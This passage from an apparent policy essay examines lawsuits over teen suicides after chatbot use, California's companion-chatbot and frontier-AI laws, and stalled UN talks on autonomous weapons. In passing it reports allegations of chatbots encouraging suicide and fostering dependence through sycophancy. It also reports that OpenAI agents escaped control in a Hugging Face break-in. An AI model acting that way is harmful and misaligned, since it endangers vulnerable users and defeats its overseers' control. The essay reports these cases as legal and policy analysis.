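Such cases can't show how common the harm is, because the committee took them mainly from news reports, some about lawsuits, and millions of people use AI companions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults can use.

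### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after intense and sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that autumn. According to a press release from California state senator Steve Padilla's office, she alleges that the company used addictive features and inappropriate content to lure her son in, and that the chatbot urged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

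Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

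Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a dedicated companion. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family when he told it about his distress, and became his "suicide coach". Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and continued the conversations while the number of self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so its account represents the plaintiffs' side.

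The bereaved family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. Brauner and Chan had named competition between companies as a cause of both present harms and extinction risk. Edelson made a similar accusation without mentioning extinction.

OpenAI expressed sympathy but denied liability. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product. Its terms prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also argued that Section 230 blocks the family's claims. This federal law protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Edelson replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was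 programmed to act", according to Insurance Journal (2025). After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who may be in distress.

The Raine case is still in progress. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had grouped it with similar lawsuits, 13 in all, so that one court could handle their shared issues. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

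### SB 243 and SB 53

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two AI bills within days of each other. Padilla's SB 243 was about companion chatbots. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 was mainly about catastrophic risk from frontier models, and replaced the broader bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

The table draws on the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and on the voting records in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) and *CA SB53* (2025).

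| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Have a public protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents; don't punish whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
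| Removed before passage | Independent audits; a ban on encouraging use through unpredictable rewards | Independent audits; penalties above $1 million |
| First Senate vote | 28–5 on 3 June | 37–0 on 28 May |
| Final Senate vote | 33–3 on 11 September | 29–8 on 13 September |
| Became law | 13 October | 29 September |

Neither law could replace the other. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as biological weapons or an AI system that evades control. The definition would not cover 60 suicides in 60 different homes, even if a chatbot contributed to all of them.

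SB 243 and SB 53 show little sign of having competed for legislative time. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered both on 8 April 2025 and passed them with no votes against. Wiener voted for SB 243, and Padilla voted for SB 53. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025), legislators sent the governor 11 AI bills that year, so they did not have to limit themselves to one danger.

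Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, while SB 243 had no outside sponsor. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed both bills.

Politicians could still have traded one bill against the other in private, and a bill analysis would not record that. The governor's office was involved in the final amendments to both bills. Both also lost their independent audits, which weakens the Seismic Foundation's hope that laws on present harms will require audits that also reduce catastrophic risk. But business groups had reasons to oppose the audits in each bill, so both bills could have lost them without a trade.

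### The contest between two companion bills

SB 243's main rival was another bill about AI companions, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how technology groups that had opposed both bills came to support SB 243 as a milder alternative. One industry coalition spent more than $50,000 in three months on ads about California politics. More than two dozen of these ads attacked AB 1064, claiming, for example, that it would "hurt classrooms".

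Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote, as the bill became weaker. The paediatricians feared that it would become "an empty gesture". Padilla answered that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) counted nearly 70 organisations in favour of AB 1064. Newsom vetoed the bill, which child-safety campaigners supported, and signed SB 243, a weaker one on the same subject. The industry lobbied heavily, and the record contains no sign that extinction warnings played a part.

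Warnings of long-term AI risk don't seem to have discredited concern about companions either. In the bill analyses, opponents raised concerns about free speech, vague definitions and the cost of lawsuits. They didn't dismiss the danger as another AI scare, though few lobbyists would have wanted to say that to legislators who had just heard from a bereaved mother.

### Federal and state action through 2026

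New York acted before California. In May 2025 its governor signed a law requiring AI companions to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond to talk of suicide, for example by directing users to crisis services. The law passed as part of the state budget and attracted less attention than the California bills.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into AI companions and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, to provide information about their safety practices. That month senators heard from parents whose children had died after talking to chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) says this scrutiny shaped state and federal proposals, most of which focused on transparency, safety protocols and protection for young people.

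California passed a stronger law a year later. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as one of 13 bills to protect children online. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could be liable if they fail to act. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, whose mother held his photograph at the signing. OpenAI supported the law while still contesting her lawsuit.

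The following month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harming people, especially children. The states also accuse it of encouraging dependence through sycophancy and imitated emotion, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

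The same lawsuits also warn of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Lawyers are therefore using a failure of control, the kind of event that worries people who fear an AI takeover, to argue that a company also can't be trusted with children.

The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This appears to be its 2023 pledge to spend a fifth of that power on learning to control superintelligent AI. If so, a promise OpenAI made because of a long-term risk has become evidence in a case about present harms. This fits well with van Lente's idea that promises turn into requirements, although a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable for breaking this one.

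These lawsuits are better evidence of mobilisation than anything in the history of SB 243, but the escaped OpenAI agents are a secondary part of them. The states filed the suits three weeks before elections in which candidates campaigned on children's use of chatbots, and two months after a major settlement with Meta over teenagers and social media. They might well have sued OpenAI even if its agents had never escaped.

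### Child-safety groups and existential-risk groups

Child-safety campaigners helped to pass SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. Its supporters included Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute and several youth groups, as well as the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory.

Help in the other direction is harder to find. Eight organisations officially supported SB 243 in July 2025, and four of them are also among the 48 supporters of SB 53. All four campaign on technology or children's issues, and only one still supported SB 243 in September. No organisation founded to address existential risk is on SB 243's July or September list of supporters.

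Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, among the bill's supporters. Young people founded Encode in 2020 to oppose the use of algorithms in bail decisions, so it is not purely an existential-risk group. Its support for both bills shows that one organisation can campaign on both long-term AI risks and present harms.

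Other organisations worked on both long-term risks and present harms. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 53, joined Garcia at a press conference for SB 243 in July 2025 (StateScoop, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology, which became known for criticising addictive social media, advised the Raines' lawyers.

The Californian bills don't fit well with the suspicion that people who fear catastrophe join such campaigns mainly to win public support, as the Seismic Foundation recommended. Seismic ran its message test in October 2025, after the legislature had passed all three bills. The Secure AI Project argued for SB 53 by citing the risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had appointed.

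When some child-safety campaigners alleged bad faith, they were accusing companies. The founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction blamed "dirty tricks" by technology groups for the weakening of SB 243. The 2026 law binds OpenAI whatever its reasons for supporting it, but that support could attract the same suspicion, because a company facing lawsuits over suicides benefits from being seen to support protection for teenagers.

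The more charitable explanation for these alliances is that the groups distrust the same companies. For example, SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and an early version of AB 1064, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), also protected whistleblowers. Both groups also had reason to resist a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering again that September.

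### Victims, social media and general alarm

Identifiable victims influenced the Californian bills. Padilla cited Setzer's death as a reason for SB 243, and Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. The day after the Raines sued, Padilla (2025) wrote to fellow legislators that the case made it "necessary" for the bill to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. Bauer-Kahan said the outcry over such cases had helped AB 1064 get through the legislature.

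New York acted in May 2025, and SB 243 passed the Senate in June, almost three months before the Raine lawsuit. Raine's death therefore can't have started this legislation, though Setzer's could have. Despite public anger, legislators narrowed SB 243 and AB 1064 in amendments on 4 and 5 September, less than two weeks after the Raines sued.

An earlier death led to much less action. In March 2023 the *Brussels Times* reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after a chatbot persuaded him to sacrifice himself for the planet. The report appeared six days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, so a critic could argue that the debate about powerful AI drew attention away from his death. But the man was an adult in another country, and American legislators had no grieving constituent to invite to a hearing.

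Experience with social media seems to have influenced how people responded to AI companions more than when they responded. Padilla said that legislators had "missed a window" to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. Organisations such as Common Sense Media already knew how to campaign on children's use of technology, and the attorneys general could adapt the claims they had made against Meta. But worries about social media were years old by 2025, so they don't explain why legislators turned to chatbots that spring.

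General alarm about AI is the hardest influence to isolate. Padilla said AI would "fundamentally reshape our world" and compared its impact to that of the industrial revolution, but the analyses of SB 243 don't mention extinction or an AI takeover. Two years of hearing that AI was dangerous may still have made legislators more willing to regulate chatbots. They were also voting on SB 53, so nobody can say how they would have treated AI companions without those warnings.

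MultiState was tracking 1,093 AI bills across all 50 states in 2025. Researchers could check whether companion bills advanced further in states whose legislators had also debated catastrophic risk than in similar states whose legislators had not. They would need to account for local deaths and each state's earlier laws on social media, because California had more of both than most states.

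## Autonomous weapons in campaigns and treaty talks

Diplomats who want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked in a forum where a single country can block an agreement, whereas California's legislators could outvote the opponents of a law on AI companions. The diplomats began there in 2014, nine years before the extinction statement, so their record covers the years before and after warnings of extinction became prominent. The campaign for a treaty also has its own frightening image, the killer robot, which may have helped or hindered it.

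### A forum where one country can refuse

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have added five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon, and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal even if every other country agrees to it (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

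In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to study autonomous weapons. In practice the experts are government delegations. They can draft and recommend a text, but the member states decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The member states hold a major review conference about every five years.

The group first met in November 2017, when 22 countries wanted a ban, according to IndustryWeek's *Calls Mount for Action on ‘Killer Robots’ After UN Talks* (2017). The following year, a few countries, including the United States and Russia, blocked a move to formal negotiations, UNIAN reported. At the December 2021 review conference, members agreed only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel as opponents of binding rules. American officials had argued that such weapons could have benefits, including greater precision (Cyprus Mail,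 2021).

### *Slaughterbots*

During the experts' first meeting, campaigners showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute had made to win support for a ban. In the film, a company head presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at the person and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the film only combines and shrinks existing technologies, and that there is still time to prevent such a future.

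The film *Slaughterbots* is a warning about who might get hold of a cheap weapon. Its drones do what their owners want, unlike the AI in the *Terminator* films, which escapes human control.

Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that its plot depended on several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce the drones, fail to develop defences and let terrorists obtain them, and that the terrorists would then organise large-scale attacks. Russell, Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied that mass production was likely without a treaty and that defences against many small drones were weak.

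Events have partly supported both sides. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine in one year. But human pilots fly many of those drones, and no terrorist group has carried out a massacre like the one in the film.

Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots*, but its effect on governments is hard to find. The United States and Russia blocked negotiations the year after it appeared, and again in 2021, a few weeks after the institute released a sequel. Support for a treaty has grown considerably since 2017, but so has the use of drones in war, which is a more obvious reason for diplomats to worry.

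### What the image of a killer robot can hide

The phrase "killer robots" works as a headline and makes a dry legal subject easy to remember. Critics think it makes autonomous weapons seem like a problem for the future, because it brings to mind a humanoid machine that turns on its makers. That impression could benefit people who already have such weapons.

Two governments' definitions show how this might work. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this definition differed from those of most other governments. That same year, Chinese diplomats proposed that the talks should cover only weapons with several extreme features, such as being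 impossible to switch off and learning in ways that went beyond human expectations. A ban on such weapons would leave almost every existing weapon legal.

These definitions resemble the out-of-control machines of science fiction, but films may not have influenced them. A government that wants to keep its weapons has good reason to define the banned ones narrowly, however the public imagines autonomous weapons.

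Supporters of a treaty now stress that autonomous weapons already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls them "no longer a distant threat" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the ICRC and the UN secretary-general made the same point in a joint appeal in August 2026. Human Rights Watch adds that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, although armies have limited their targets, where they operate and for how long. The Stop Killer Robots campaign has kept its dramatic name but broadened its subject, and its website has a section on how these weapons could reinforce racial discrimination.

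Emphasizing present harms can also mislead. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) describes drone attacks on homes and hospitals in Ukraine and on civilians in Sudan, but does not distinguish drones that choose their own targets from piloted ones. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not address attacks in which a pilot chooses the target.

In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked such weapons may have chosen or remembered different films. Still, the finding does not support the idea that science fiction makes people take the issue less seriously.

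In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were less opposed to autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or that the weapons would protect American troops. This is a problem for campaign films like *Slaughterbots*, because viewers who see a terrible weapon in an enemy's hands might want a ban, but they might also want their own country to have it first.

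### The votes in the General Assembly

Because one country can block a decision in the CCW, supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but aren't binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Position of the United States |
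|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | For |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | For |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Against |

In 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been high and fairly steady, but the resolutions are cautious. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations instead of negotiations because, as Human Rights Watch reported, the United States and a few other states strongly opposed negotiating. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations in New York in May 2025.

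The dates count against a strong claim that warnings of long-term AI risk crowd out attention to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* records that the First Committee adopted its first resolution on these weapons on 1 November 2023. On the same day, ministers and company heads opened the Bletchley summit, which left the weapons off its agenda. Governments could do both because they sent different people to each. Grunewald's search data don't clearly show crowding out of autonomous weapons either.

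On 1 December 2025, the Assembly also passed its first resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some experts fear that false data could corrupt these systems and lead to a hasty launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The vote was 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This was much weaker support than the resolution on autonomous weapons received. If warnings of extinction had drawn diplomats towards the largest catastrophes, the nuclear resolution should have done well.

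Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, voted against the nuclear resolution, as did France, the United States and Russia. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them. Countries' votes seem to have depended more on which weapons they owned or relied on for protection than on how large the danger was or when it might arrive.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

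The Group of Governmental Experts finished three years of drafting on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed some of the text, which affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But the United States, Russia and others had insisted on cuts. The final version no longer covers how companies design and develop the weapons, and it no longer mentions ethics, predictability or reliability.

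*The Washington Post* later reported that American and Russian delegates proposed changes for about 15 hours in a closed session. Each side had around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. One source called it death by a thousand paper cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

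By then 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 members of the CCW, a majority of its membership. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates spent the week in informal talks.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal changed. Early in the week a majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. delegates had removed both, and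 under the final text the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

States will decide only afterwards whether that instrument should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on negotiations. Some supporters now want to leave the CCW and write a treaty among willing countries, as others did for cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty could set a standard, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

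### Fear of machines and freedom for armies

There is little sign that talk of extinction contributed to this failure. The countries that blocked negotiations in 2026 had also done so in 2018 and 2021, when few politicians were discussing extinction from AI, and their arguments had little to do with it. Jurist reports that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and wanted to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. If talk of extinction had discredited concerns about autonomous weapons, opponents of negotiations would dismiss the weapons as science fiction, but neither country's argument depends on doing so.

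The United States changed its position most clearly, voting in favor in 2024 and against in 2025, after President Trump had taken office. His government also voted against the resolutions on nuclear control and on military AI in general. A wish to keep military options open explains all three votes. Distraction by warnings of extinction does not explain them, because this government had shown less interest in that subject than the previous one.

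Mobilisation is also hard to demonstrate. In the 2024 resolution, states expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, but these worries are older than the extinction statement. Both debates use the phrase "human control", but the ICRC means that a person decides on the use of force, while someone who fears an AI takeover means that humanity can still stop its machines. A commander could have full control of obedient drones and still use them to kill civilians.

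At least one organisation, the Future of Life Institute, kept working on autonomous weapons, the subject of its 2015 letter, while also warning about superhuman AI. After the review conference, Tegmark complained on the institute's behalf that consensus had produced "an empty agreement". The institute may have given weapons a smaller share of its money and time, but only its budgets could show that.

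### Military exclusions in AI governance

Laws and institutions for civilian AI mostly do not cover military uses. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Commission had already excluded military systems from its first draft in April 2021, so warnings that became prominent in 2023 cannot have caused the exclusion.

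The Council of Europe's AI treaty also excludes national defence, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its powers. Biden's 2023 executive order left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which followed a year later. The Bletchley organisers left other harms to existing forums, and a forum for autonomous weapons already existed.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a more ambiguous case. Ministers directed it towards criminals and hostile states, not the British armed forces. A focus on extreme dangers could make that choice look natural because it draws attention to enemies and rogue systems. But few governments would let a civilian research body inspect their weapons anyway.

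Although each exclusion is defensible by itself, together they leave the issue to international law, and so largely to the CCW, where Russia or the United States can block any new rule. Autonomous weapons can therefore go without binding rules even when most governments are paying attention to them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a company that often warns of AI catastrophe, came into conflict with the US Defense Department over autonomous weapons. Its contract with the department barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the government, not a contractor, should decide how to use the tools it buys, and denied that it planned either of the forbidden uses.

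Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He objected to mass surveillance as a threat to democratic values. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because, he wrote, current AI was not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

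Amodei did not give extinction or AI takeover as reasons for refusing, but he had warned of a different long-term risk a month earlier. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that swarms of autonomous drones could help a dictator to seize or keep power. His refusal in February was consistent with that long-term concern, which fits mobilisation, but he could have made the argument about reliability without believing anything about the far future.

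The company's warnings may also have lost it goodwill. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favor. If officials already thought the company alarmist, they may have been quicker to punish it. But the department wanted the same "any lawful use" terms from other AI companies, so the demand itself did not depend on Anthropic's reputation.

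A 2023 Pentagon directive provides for human judgement in the review of autonomous weapons, but the government can rewrite this policy and change what is permitted. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and by late September nobody had published a new version, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarises the *Washington Post* report.

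The same report describes a use of AI that Anthropic's limit on weapons did not clearly cover. On the first day of the war with Iran, the American military used the company's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets. If a person approved each strike, this was not a fully autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if that person had little time to check. A requirement for human review of targets that AI selects would have covered this kind of system, but the United States and Russia removed it from the Geneva text.
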